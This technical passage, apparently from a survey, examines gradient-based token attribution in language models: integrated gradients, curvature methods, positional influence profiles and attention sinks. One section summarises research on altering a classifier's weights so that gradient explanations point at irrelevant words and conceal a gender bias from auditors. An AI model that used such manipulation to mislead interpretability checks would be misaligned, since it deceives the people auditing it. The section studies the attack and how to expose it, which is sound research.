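Liu and colleagues examined this path for the LLaMA-3.2 prompt in which they had used the ordinary gradient norm to trace the prediction "liberal" to "Columbia". Integrated gradients gave much larger scores to the first tokens of the prompt, which obscured "Columbia". They then measured every token's gradient norm at several points on the path. At $\alpha \approx 0.01$, where the prompt is almost entirely erased, the scores were highest for the early tokens and fell roughly exponentially with position. Because gradients are large at this scale, this part of the path weighed heavily in the average.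 Further along, the highest scores often went to function words such as "and". The pattern approached that of the ordinary gradient only near the real prompt. Liu and colleagues attribute the early-token scores to attention sinks, which are tokens that draw much attention but contribute little content.

This diagnosis covers one prompt. Liu and colleagues' version of the method also takes the length of each token's integrated vector, so its scores have no sign and lose completeness, meaning they no longer add up to $f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}')$. With signed scores, a researcher can compare the total with this difference to check whether a sum over a few points approximates the integral well. Liu and colleagues used 20 points, which takes about 20 times the computation of an ordinary gradient. A coarse sum is least reliable where the gradient changes quickly.

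Their benchmark results are less one-sided than this example. They replaced each method's top-ranked tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell, with higher scores for larger falls. Integrated gradients came first in one of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, Gemma-3 4B on German-to-English translation. It scored 1.34 there, against 1.20 for Fisher Scope and 1.06 for the ordinary gradient norm. It had a better average than the ordinary gradient norm in five of the 12 combinations, including all four that used Qwen2.5 models. So the distortion on the path doesn't always make the ranking worse.

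Integrated gradients' single win may be due more to the test than to the model. When Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with a padding token instead of zeros, integrated gradients scored 0.42 on the same model and dataset, level with the ordinary gradient norm and behind Temperature Scope at 0.48. They suggest that Gemma's mixture of local and global attention may favour integrated gradients, but the attention layers were the same in both tests. It may also have helped that zeros were both the start of the integration path and the replacement for the removed tokens. This can't be the whole explanation either, because it was also true of the 11 combinations that integrated gradients didn't win.

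### Adding second-order terms

If the trouble is that gradients ignore curvature, another repair is to measure the curvature. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, do this for decoder-only models. Their score for token $i$ is

$$M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma K_i)$$

and has three components:

- $S_i$ measures curvature: how much the gradient at token $i$ changes when that token's embedding moves.
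- $K_i$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token, which the researcher obtains by masking it and running the model again.
- $M_i$ is a weight based on attention. It follows attention across the layers to the final position, takes account of the size of the vectors that the heads copy, and sums to one over the prompt.

Pramanik and colleagues set both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to 0.5. For a 50-token prompt in GPT2-XL, the full matrix of second derivatives would have 80,000 rows and 80,000 columns, or 6.4 billion entries. They avoid computing this matrix by estimating $S_i$ from its products with random vectors of 1s and −1s. Computing these products takes extra backward passes.

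The argument for using curvature relies on an exact form of Taylor's theorem, in which the error of the first-order estimate equals a single second-order term. That term uses the curvature at some unknown point between the two inputs, but HETA measures the curvature at the real prompt. In the saturation example, the curvature needed to explain the effect of removing $a$ is about eleven times the curvature at $a = 3$. Measuring local curvature helps when the curvature stays roughly constant over the whole removal step, which is not the case for a saturated function.

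Pramanik and colleagues give an example in which curvature doesn't help. Take $f = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at $x_1 = x_2 = 0$. The gradient and the second derivatives are zero there, yet raising $x_1$ to 2.1 raises the output to 0.1. Integrated gradients from the baseline (−1, −1) also gives zero, and they present this as a failure of both the gradient and integrated gradients. But the output is the same at the baseline as at the real input, so zero is the correct value for the effect of moving to the baseline. The example shows that an input can matter for some changes and not for others.

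When tokens are redundant, the HETA paper's two definitions of $S_i$ give different results. In the example above, each input's own second derivative is zero, while the mixed derivative with respect to $a$ and $b$ is −1. The main-text formula uses only a token's own block of second derivatives, so it gives zero for both inputs. The appendix uses the token's whole row, including its interactions with other tokens, so it gives 1 for each. The masking term $K_i$ can't compensate for the main-text formula's zeros, because masking one redundant token leaves the prediction unchanged.

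HETA has no first-order term, so in a linear model its score depends entirely on masking and attention. The score already includes a single-token ablation, so good agreement with an ablation test isn't by itself evidence that curvature corrects the gradient's errors. Because $M_i$ multiplies the rest of the score, a token with a very small attention weight gets a very small score even if masking it changes the prediction considerably.

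### Models altered to mislead the gradient

The disagreements described so far arise in ordinary models, but people can also create them deliberately. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) altered text classifiers in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* so that the gradients were large for irrelevant words while the predictions stayed almost the same.

A function's slope can change a lot while its output barely changes. For example, adding $0.001 \sin(1000a)$ to a function changes its output by at most 0.001, but can change its slope with respect to $a$ by as much as 1, which is about a hundred times the original slope in the saturation example.

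Wang and colleagues achieved something similar by training a second, smaller network to give every class the same probability and to have large gradients on chosen tokens, either the first word or stop words such as "the" and "of". They added its output to the output of a classifier built on BERT, a language model that uses context from both directions. The small network contributed almost nothing to the decision but largely determined the gradient. They could also interleave the two networks' weights so that the result loaded as an ordinary BERT-large model.

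The merged models gave the same predictions as the originals 99% of the time on sentiment analysis and 98% on natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Each word's score was the absolute value of gradient × input, rather than the gradient norm. The first word had the highest score in 8.3% of the sentiment examples before merging and 99.5% afterwards. The manipulation was weaker on question answering, where the first word scored highest in 49% of cases.

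Integrated gradients was much harder to manipulate. The share of sentiment examples in which it ranked the first word highest rose only from 2.2% to 2.8%. This fits the formula above, because the rapid rises and falls of the added term largely cancel along a path, and the total depends on the outputs at the two ends. But when Wang and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients, the share rose to 47.8%.

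They tested this on a classifier that labels biographies as those of surgeons or physicians and relies partly on gender. Gender pronouns scored 15% above the average token in the original model and 56% below it in the altered one, so an auditor using this method could have missed the bias. Removing the first word would have exposed the manipulation, because the prediction would hardly have changed. Such an attack requires control of the model's weights. For a model that hasn't been tampered with, the example shows only that correct predictions don't guarantee informative gradients.

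### What the impossibility theorems cover

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular methods can do no better than random guessing at the basic task of inferring how a model behaves near a given input. The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness has the meaning given above, but an average over many baselines is also allowed. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. SHAP averages the effect of adding a feature over all subsets of the other features.

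With a single input, completeness requires the score to equal $f(x) - f(x')$. Suppose the baseline is $x' = 0$ and the input is $x = 1$, with $f(0) = 0$ and $f(1) = 1$. One function could rise steadily from 0 to 1, while another rises to 2 and then falls, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. Both get a score of 1, but a small increase in the input raises the first output and lowers the second. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same problem can arise in any model class rich enough to contain simple piecewise linear functions, whatever local behaviour the researcher wants to detect. This includes neural networks of moderate size.

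The theorems don't cover plain gradients or gradient norms, because neither is complete. They also don't cover two other local methods: SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the transformer's outputs near that input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to a feature when the changes are small enough. They add that it can fail for larger changes, and removing a token is usually a large change.

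The theorems also don't settle whether integrated gradients can measure removal, because they assume that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the researcher is asking about. That assumption fails when the researcher asks what happens if the input moves to the baseline itself. In the saturation example, integrated gradients gives exactly the effects of removal.

Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular and three image datasets to test whether attribution methods could tell if raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature. They varied each feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to random. They did not test language models, so these results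 are at most a warning that a gradient can quickly become uninformative as the change to the input grows.

They recommend instead stating the question precisely and then running the model on many changed inputs. This can take a lot of compute. In one example, the task is to detect whether a 5% change in ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, moves the output by more than 1%. If the output can never change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of the sensitive models without false alarms.

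## Why do the first and the most recent tokens score high whatever they say?

Part of a token's gradient norm depends on its position in the prompt and would be much the same for a different word. Researchers can isolate this part by averaging the scores at each position across many unrelated prompts, which gives an influence profile. The profile would be roughly flat if only the words mattered, but in pretrained models it is usually high at both ends and lower in between. The extra influence of tokens near the start is called primacy bias, and that of tokens near the end is called recency bias.

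A better-known finding, the lost-in-the-middle effect, has the same U shape. In 2023, Nelson Liu and others moved the relevant document around in a long question-answering prompt and found that models did best when it was near the beginning or the end. Their finding concerns how often a model answers correctly, while an influence profile concerns sensitivity to small changes in the embeddings, so neither implies the other.

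The causal mask, the residual connections and the position encoding can all shape the profile. An example with four tokens and two layers is enough to show how each works.

### Four tokens and two layers

Suppose a transformer has no MLP blocks, and each layer has one attention head that ignores content and spreads its weight evenly over the current and earlier positions. Position 1 can attend only to itself, position 2 gives half its weight to each of the first two positions, and position 4 gives a quarter to each of the first four. If the head also copies hidden states unchanged, a token's influence on the final position is the total weight of all the routes its information can take to get there.

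A single layer with a causal mask doesn't favour early tokens, because each token has one route and every route has a weight of 0.25.

With two layers, information can stop at another position on the way. Token 1 can stop at any of the four positions, and its share is

$$\tfrac14\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14\right) \approx 0.521$$

The quarter outside the brackets is the weight that position 4 gives each stop in the second layer. The numbers inside are the weights that the stops give token 1 in the first layer. Token 4 can stop only at position 4, because earlier positions can't attend to it, so its share is 1/4 × 1/4, or about 0.063. Early tokens have more routes, and some pass through early positions, which divide their attention among fewer tokens.

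This calculation is a small attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers and reads each token's influence from the final position's row. It still lacks the residual connection, which carries each hidden state forward unchanged alongside the attention output. In 2020, Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed representing this connection by averaging each attention matrix with the identity matrix. Token 4 then gains a route that skips attention in both layers, with a weight of 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25, and its share rises to 0.391. No other token has such a route, because information moves between positions only through attention.

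Some models also favour nearby tokens directly. ALiBi (attention with linear biases) subtracts $m(i-j)$ from the score with which position $i$ compares itself to position $j$, where the slope $m$ is a fixed number for each head. If $m = \ln 2$, or about 0.69, the attention weight halves with every step back. The five cases give the final position these influences:

| Attention in each layer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
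|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, one layer | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Uniform, two layers | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| Uniform, two layers, half identity | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |
| Halving, two layers | 0.185 | 0.236 | 0.295 | 0.284 |
| Halving, two layers, half identity | 0.080 | 0.126 | 0.207 | 0.588 |

With uniform attention and a residual path, influence forms a U shape across positions, highest at the two ends, even though none of the tokens has any content. With the steep ALiBi slope and the same residual path, influence rises steadily towards the end, and the first tokens no longer have an advantage.

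The U shape also depends on depth. With uniform attention and half-and-half mixing, each additional layer multiplies token 4's share by 5/8. After five layers, that share is 0.095, below token 3's 0.109, so the curve no longer rises at the last token.

### The profile before training

A rollout follows attention weights, and a gradient norm need not agree with it. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, explains why the two should agree in a network with random weights. Within one layer, the derivative of the hidden state at position $i$ with respect to the incoming hidden state at position $j$ has three terms:

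$$\frac{\partial x_i^{l}}{\partial x_j^{l-1}} = \delta_{ij} I + a_{ij} W_V W_O + (\text{effect through the attention weights})$$

The first term comes from the residual connection and is present only when $i = j$. The second comes from the content the head copies from $j$. The third arises because changing the vector at $j$ also changes how much attention each position receives. Before training, queries and keys are random and almost unrelated, so attention is nearly uniform and the third term is small. If we treat $W_V W_O$ as a single number and leave out the MLP blocks, as Chowdhury does, we get the uniform example above with more tokens and more layers.

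For a long prompt the profile has a closed form. Let $x$ be a token's position as a fraction of the prompt's length, so that $x = 1$ is the final token. With $H$ layers of attention and no residual path, the influence density is

$$\rho_H(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln \frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}$$

For $H = 1$ this is flat. For $H = 6$, a token in the middle of the prompt gets about 0.13% of what it would get in a flat profile, and half of the total influence falls on the first 0.35% of the prompt. If each layer gives weight $\alpha$ to attention and $1 - \alpha$ to the residual path, the density becomes

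$$\rho_H(x) = (1-\alpha)^H\, \delta(1-x) + \sum_{r=1}^{H} \binom{H}{r} \alpha^r (1-\alpha)^{H-r} \frac{1}{(r-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{r-1}$$

Here $r$ is the number of layers in which a route uses attention. The first term, a spike at the final token, comes from the route that uses no attention.

With 24 layers and $\alpha = 1/2$, this spike contains only about 0.000006% of the total influence, but in a prompt of 2,048 tokens that is about 85 times the share of the token just before it. A ranking of recent tokens would put the final one far ahead, although almost all the influence is at the beginning of the prompt. Chowdhury plots the profiles on a logarithmic scale, which makes such a spike visible.

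To test the formula, Chowdhury initialized the 24-layer model Qwen2-0.5B with random weights and measured gradient norms over 2,048 tokens. The scalar output was the sum of all the logits, since the test didn't concern any particular prediction. The measured profile had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.99 with the theory. This correlation is a weak test of the spike at the last token, because the spike covers only one of the 2,048 positions. A curve that fell steadily from the first token to the last could also correlate above 0.99 with a profile that had a spike. The measured curve does show the spike when plotted, and untrained GPT-2 models show the same shape.

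Removing the position encoding from the untrained Qwen2 model made almost no difference. Qwen2 uses RoPE (rotary position embedding), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. A random vector with no preferred direction is just as random after a rotation, so RoPE can't make untrained attention favour nearby tokens. ALiBi is different because it adds a bias towards recent tokens directly to the attention scores. The table shows that this bias has an effect even when the content of queries and keys has none.

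### What pretraining changes

Chowdhury then compared the untrained network with the pretrained version of Qwen2-0.5B, averaging over 200 sequences from Natural Questions, a dataset of questions and Wikipedia documents. The pretrained network had a deeper U shape: the ratio between the highest and lowest parts of its profile was about 1,000, compared with about 100 for the untrained network.

Training also spread the rise at the end, which in theory affects only the final token, over the last 10–15% of the prompt, and it added sharp spikes elsewhere. To find out what caused the spikes, Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators, so that a new document began at the same positions in every sequence. The pretrained model's spikes lined up with these boundaries, while the untrained model's profile stayed smooth. So the pretrained model had learned to respond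 to a change of document, and this gives the first tokens of a new passage high scores even in the middle of a prompt.

A short training run suggests that some of this happens early. Chowdhury trained a fresh copy of the model for 100 steps on one 2,048-token sequence per step. Spikes appeared within about 50 steps, and the middle of the profile became lower relative to the final token. But 100 steps cover only about 200,000 tokens, far too few to show what full pretraining does to the middle. Using the sum of all the logits as the scalar output is also a problem, because a trained model's profile for that sum may differ from its profile for the target token.

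### Why trained models don't collapse onto the first token

Wu, Wang and colleagues had earlier analyzed attention without a residual path in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025). Softmax never gives an available position a weight of exactly zero, so some influence moves to token 1 in every layer. That influence can't move away again, because position 1 attends only to itself. As the number of layers grows, the first token's share of the influence therefore approaches 1, and the other shares shrink at least exponentially. The proof assumes that the query, key and value matrices stay within certain bounds. Limiting each position to a window of recent tokens slows this convergence but doesn't prevent it.

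ALiBi shifts influence in the opposite direction, towards the end of the prompt. For a fixed number of layers, $t + 1$, Wu and colleagues find that influence peaks about $t/(e^m - 1)$ positions before the end. In the four-token example, $t = 1$ and $e^m = 2$, so the peak is one position back, at token 3, which matches the table's fourth row. A steeper slope $m$ moves the peak towards the end of the prompt, and more layers move it towards the beginning.

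Trained models don't collapse in this way, and Wu and colleagues left the discrepancy as an open problem. Herasimchyk and colleagues try to resolve it by including the residual path. They write each layer as $(1 - \lambda_t) I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}$, where $A^{(t)}$ describes how attention moves information in layer $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is the weight of attention relative to the residual path. They prove that in an infinitely deep model, later tokens keep some influence if the sum of the $\lambda_t$ is finite, and all influence collapses onto the first token if the sum is infinite.

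A fixed $\lambda_t$ of one half therefore leads to collapse as well. In a 36-layer model with uniform attention and a 256-token prompt, it would leave the final token less than a ten-billionth of the total. Herasimchyk and colleagues instead estimate $\lambda_t$ from the model's own vectors:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\|X^{(t)}\| + \|\mathrm{Attn}\| - \|X^{(t-1)}\|}{2\,\|X^{(t)}\|}$$

Here $X^{(t-1)}$ is the layer's input, Attn is what attention adds, and $X^{(t)}$ is their sum. If the input vector has length 10 and attention adds a perpendicular vector of length 2, the sum has length 10.2 and $\lambda_t$ is about 0.11. If the added vector points in the opposite direction to the input, the sum has length 8 and $\lambda_t$ is zero.

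They compared the resulting rollouts with gradient profiles of ten pretrained models, from 3 to 176 billion parameters. Half of the models use ALiBi, and the others use RoPE in all or some of their layers. For the ALiBi models, they set the content part of the attention scores to zero, so $A^{(t)}$ contains only the mask and the slopes. Doing the same for the other five models would also remove the effect of RoPE, so they instead averaged each position's actual contribution to the attention output over the corpus. The ALiBi comparison is therefore the better test of what the profile looks like without content, although its mixing weights still come from trained models.

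Disagreement was measured by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the prompt's length. Over 30 combinations of model and corpus, with 256-token prompts, the mean distance from the gradient profile was 0.62 (about 158 positions) for attention alone, 0.60 for half-and-half mixing and 0.09 (about 23 positions) for the measured mixing.

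The first two rollouts are weak baselines because both put most of their weight near the first token. If a profile puts all its weight on the first token, its distance from the measured profile equals the average position of the measured influence. The figure of 0.62 therefore means that this average lies roughly 62% of the way through the prompt, so the influence is weighted toward the end. A flat profile would have been a harder baseline to beat, since its average is at 50% and its distance from the measured profile could be as low as 0.12.

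Some details also depend on the set-up:

- With 2,048-token prompts from Wikipedia, measured mixing had almost no advantage over half-and-half mixing for two ALiBi models. The distances were 0.14 and 0.15 for BLOOM-7B1, and 0.16 and 0.18 for MPT-7B. For the five RoPE models the advantage remained large.
- A simpler estimate of $\lambda_t$, the length of the attention output divided by the two branches' combined lengths, raised the mean distance on one corpus from 0.10 to 0.24. It did better than the main formula for three of the five ALiBi models but much worse for some of the others.

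Changing the models gives better evidence that residual mixing affects the profile. Herasimchyk and colleagues multiplied the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models and left the residual path unchanged. Weaker attention should shift influence from the first tokens to the last, and stronger attention should do the reverse. They calculated the expected changes in the shares of the first 26 and last 26 positions before measuring them. All 24 changes were in the predicted direction, although four had confidence intervals that included zero. The results aren't independent, because influence that leaves one end often goes to the other.

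The predicted sizes of the changes match the measurements less well. In MPT-7B, weaker attention should have raised the share of the last 26 positions by 8.9 percentage points, but the measured rise was 1.6. Herasimchyk and colleagues suggest the gap arises because changing one layer's attention output also changes the attention in later layers, which their calculation holds fixed.

### Recency within a model, and different kinds of words

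Position and wording are hard to separate completely in ordinary text, because some words are more common at the start of a sentence or document. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) avoided this problem by sliding a ten-word window along each text one word at a time, so that every word analysed appeared at each of the ten positions. The paper used eight texts and a scrambled version of one of them, with GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. The average profiles of score by position correlated above 0.99 across texts, including the scrambled one. Grammar and meaning therefore had very little effect on the average shape, though they may still matter a lot in a single prompt.

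Rahimi and colleagues used layer conductance, which differs slightly from a gradient norm. It estimates how much the hidden state at each position contributes to the next-token logit in each layer. Like integrated gradients, it uses a path that starts from zero embeddings. In the early layers, the last two of the ten positions had 30–40% of the total, compared with the 20% they would have if all positions contributed equally. Their share grew with every layer until the final position had almost all of the total. The share of the first two positions was highest in the early layers, above 25% in Llama-3 and GPT-Neo, but it was low in every layer of Phi-2.

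Rahimi and colleagues use "depth" differently from Wu and colleagues, which is why this result seems to contradict Wu and colleagues' finding that depth favours early tokens. Wu and colleagues study how adding layers to a model changes which input tokens matter. Rahimi and colleagues compare hidden states at different layers of one model, and their last-layer result must be extreme because the model predicts the next token from the final hidden state alone. The early-layer figures are more relevant to scores on input embeddings.

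They also found that the profile depends on the kind of word. Function words, such as determiners and prepositions, had more of their influence at recent positions in most layers, while content words, such as nouns and verbs, had more at early positions. With 50-word windows, this difference was significant only in the early layers. In the Eiffel Tower prompt, the final token "of" is both recent and a function word, so a high score for it would be unsurprising for both reasons.

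### Architecture, training or data?

Chowdhury disagrees with Herasimchyk and colleagues about how much of the U shape comes from the architecture alone. Chowdhury objects that a rollout using mixing weights from trained models can't separate the effects of architecture from those of learning. Herasimchyk and colleagues reply that Chowdhury's model is a special case with uniform attention and constant mixing. In the long-prompt limit, that model produces a spike at the final token, while trained models have broad profiles. Both points seem right. The untrained networks show that training isn't necessary for high scores at the ends, but the theory of untrained networks doesn't explain how wide the rise at the end becomes, or why it outweighs the rise at the beginning in the ten trained models.

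They also differ on position encodings. Chowdhury argues that attempts to flatten them treat a symptom, but the evidence comes from untrained networks with RoPE. Wu and colleagues show that RoPE can favour nearby tokens once queries and keys point in similar directions and the model relies on the slowly rotating components. The effect is much weaker than ALiBi's because those components rotate very little per token. So RoPE may have no effect on the profile before training and a modest one afterwards.

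None of these effects guarantees a U-shaped pattern of influence. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) studies the squared gradient norm at each position in a mathematical model with continuous depth. Causal masking can amplify the influence of early tokens. Residual connections can carry an advantage for the last tokens back to the input, but don't create that advantage. Proving that the middle is lower than both ends requires further conditions. For a single next-token prediction, the final position has an advantage because the backward pass starts there, though that advantage can fade on the way to the input. In a three-token example from Herasimchyk and colleagues, the middle token gets 84% of the influence because the final position attends almost entirely to it, even though the example satisfies the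 main assumptions of their theory.

Normalization may also contribute. Herasimchyk and colleagues describe a 2026 paper by Junu Kim and others, which shows in a simplified model that LayerNorm makes attention scores in the second layer favour recent tokens. That result concerns attention in one layer, so it doesn't show how much of this preference reaches the full profile. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave normalization out and still match the ALiBi profiles fairly well. However, their mixing weights come from models that contain normalization, so those weights may include some of its effect.

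The effect of training data is clearest for accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to find which of eight items matched a query and give its label. When the match was equally likely at every position, deeper networks favoured early items. Among the training distributions they tried, two-layer networks with position encodings were most accurate at both ends only when the data favoured both the first and the last item. These networks are far from real language models, but the results show that a U-shaped accuracy pattern can depend on the training data.

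A low gradient norm in the middle of a prompt doesn't prove that the model can't use the information there. Neither Chowdhury nor Herasimchyk and colleagues claim that an influence profile measures retrieval accuracy. Chowdhury argues that the profile's low middle makes retrieval there difficult, but tests only gradients. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection between influence and retrieval to future work. Rahimi and colleagues also cite studies in which the lost-in-the-middle effect varied with the model, the context length and the task.

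### Comparing a token with the usual score at its position

In any single prompt, we should expect the first and last tokens to score high by default. To check whether the word itself matters, a researcher can divide a token's score by the average score at the same position in many other prompts. Suppose "of" has 27% of the total gradient norm in the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the last piece of "Eiffel" has 12%. If final tokens average 30% and tokens at that earlier position average 4%, the ratios are 0.9 and 3. So "of" is slightly less influential than a typical final token, and the piece of "Eiffel" is three times as influential as a typical token at its position.

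The raw score is the right measure for a researcher who wants to know the sensitivity itself. In this example, the prediction really is more sensitive to the embedding of "of" than to that of "Eiffel". The ratio shows how unusual that sensitivity is for the token's position, which is closer to what people mean when they ask which words mattered. An ablation test needs a similar control for position.

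The comparison prompts should go through the same model, with the same scalar output and the same number of tokens, because a profile for 256 tokens can't simply be rescaled to fit ten. The researcher should scale each prompt's scores to sum to one before averaging and, if there are enough prompts, can also compare function words with function words. If a prompt contains several documents, its comparison prompts should have document boundaries in the same places. Otherwise, the first word of each document may look important only because of its position.

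## Does concentrated attention show which tokens matter?

A trained attention head often gives most of its weight to one or two tokens, and it is tempting to conclude that the prediction depends on those tokens. *Attention concentration* describes how strongly a head does this. Researchers can measure it by entropy, which for the weights $a_j$ at one position is

$$H = -\sum_j a_j \ln a_j$$

The exponential of the entropy, $e^H$, is the effective number of tokens the head attends to. It is 8 when eight tokens share the weight equally, and 1 when a single token has all of it. For weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.80 and the effective number about 2.2. Later positions can attend to more tokens and therefore reach higher entropies, so a fair comparison between heads uses the same position.

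Entropy depends only on the attention weights $a_j$, but a head's output also depends on the value vectors $v_j$, which are the hidden states multiplied by $W_V$. The output is the sum of the products $a_j v_j$. Suppose the attention weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the value vectors have lengths 0.1, 2 and 1. The products then have lengths 0.07, 0.4 and 0.1, so the token with 70% of the attention contributes least to the output, and the token with 20% contributes most.

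### How a focused head responds to change

Let $o$ be the head's output. A change at token $j$ can reach $o$ through the token's value vector, or through its key, which affects the attention score $s_j$ that the softmax turns into a weight. Chowdhury calls these routes the value pathway and the score pathway. Their derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial v_j} = a_j I, \qquad \frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j} = a_j (v_j - o)$$

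The formula for the score comes from the derivative of the softmax. Raising $s_j$ raises $a_j$ at a rate of $a_j(1 - a_j)$ and lowers every other weight $a_k$ at a rate of $a_j a_k$. Multiplying each value vector by its weight's rate of change and adding the results gives $a_j v_j - a_j o$.

As $a_j$ approaches 1, $o$ approaches $v_j$, and the derivative of $o$ with respect to token $j$'s score vanishes. The derivatives with respect to the other tokens' scores also vanish, because their weights approach zero. As with the saturated weight described earlier, the head's output still changes with $v_j$ but barely changes when the scores shift slightly.

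Removing the token is a different matter. If we take token $j$ out of the softmax, the other weights grow until they sum to one again, and the output changes by

$$-\frac{a_j (v_j - o)}{1 - a_j}$$

This is the score derivative divided by $1 - a_j$, with the opposite sign. At a weight of 0.99, the effect of removal is therefore a hundred times as large as the derivative. If the three value vectors in the example are perpendicular to each other, the results are as follows:

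| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Length of value vector | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Weighted length | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Size of the score derivative | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Change in output on removal | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Token 1 contributes the least content, but removing it changes the output most because its 70% of the attention is redistributed to the other two tokens. The weight of token 2 rises from 0.2 to 0.67, and the output vector becomes more than three times as long.

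### Attention sinks

Token 1 in this example behaves like an attention sink, and sinks are very common in trained models. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the heads that gave the beginning-of-text token an average weight above 0.8. These made up 46% of the heads in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 78% in the 405B model.

The first token's content has little effect on whether it becomes an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used a looser threshold of 0.3 and prompts without a beginning-of-text token. By this measure, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B had a sink on the first token of ordinary text, and 91% had one on the first token of a random string of tokens. The sinks disappeared when the prompt was one token repeated. LLaMA models add no position vector to their embeddings, so the first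 token in such a prompt has the same hidden state as all the others.

In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's hidden state has a much larger norm than the other tokens' from about the second layer, but its keys and values have much smaller norms. It attracts attention because its key points in nearly the same direction as the later tokens' queries. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that attention sinks became steadily more common as head size grew from 8 to 128 dimensions. This fits the explanation, since a larger head has more room to separate the sink's key from the rest.

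An attention sink makes entropy misleading. Suppose a head gives 95% of its weight to the first token and shares the rest equally among 50 others. Its effective number of tokens is about 1.5, which would suggest that only one token is important. If we leave out the first token and rescale the other weights to sum to one, the effective number is 50.

But some heavily attended tokens do carry content. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of sink in image models. "No-op" sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, so heads that attended to them added almost nothing. "Broadcast" sinks had value vectors of ordinary length and sent nearly the same vector to every position. Setting a no-op sink's value vector to zero made little difference to the final representations, but removing the attention it received was disruptive.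 The three-token example shows the same contrast. The proportions of the two kinds may differ in language models, since these image models let every position attend to every other, but in both types of model the attention map alone isn't enough to tell the two kinds apart.

### Why models form sinks

One explanation is that a sink absorbs attention when a head has nothing useful to copy. Softmax weights must sum to one, so the head still has to attend to something, and attending to a token with a short value vector adds little to its output. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-text token. In their example, the beginning-of-text token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

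Gu and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the attention mechanism in small models with about 60 million parameters, not counting the embeddings:

- With ordinary softmax attention, 18% of the heads had a sink on the first token.
- They gave each head an extra learned key whose value vector was fixed at zero. The sinks moved there from the first token, with 73% of the heads using the extra key. The validation loss stayed almost the same.
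- When they gave this extra key a long fixed value vector instead, fewer than 2% of the heads still used it. Most of the sinks disappeared, although between 11% and 26% of the heads, depending on the vector, now had a sink on the first token.
- They replaced the softmax with a sigmoid function, which scores each token separately and doesn't require the weights to sum to one. Fewer than 1% of the heads then had a sink. When they made the sigmoid weights sum to one, sinks returned in 30% of the heads.

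In a billion-parameter model, switching to the unnormalized sigmoid reduced the share from 45% to 2.5%, with a slightly higher loss. This is good evidence that sinks depend on the requirement that weights sum to one, and that an empty token can serve as a sink. It doesn't explain how training picks a particular token. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a 2026 survey, lists how sinks form at later positions among the questions this account leaves open.

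The models with extra keys and zero values concentrated attention on those keys without any hidden states of very large norm. Such hidden states may be how ordinary models build a sink, but they aren't necessary if the model has another place to put the attention. In Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token rises sharply around layer 2, just when the norm of that token's hidden state becomes very large, and *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) suggests that the large norm triggers the sink.

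Barbero and colleagues explain sinks as a way to limit how much attention mixes hidden states, since too much mixing over many layers can make them nearly identical. They prove an upper bound on how sensitive one position's final hidden state can be to another token's embedding. The bound depends on the attention weights along every route between the two, so a sink lowers it by taking weight away from ordinary tokens. The proof leaves out the score pathway, and reducing the bound doesn't guarantee that the actual sensitivity falls.

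They tested the idea on Gemma 7B by changing a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracking the effect on the hidden states. The change spread much more when they removed the beginning-of-text token. But removing the token may also have damaged the model. A small model they trained with this token always at the start had a validation loss of 2.69 with the token and 7.56 without it. If Gemma is affected similarly, this damage may explain some of the extra spread.

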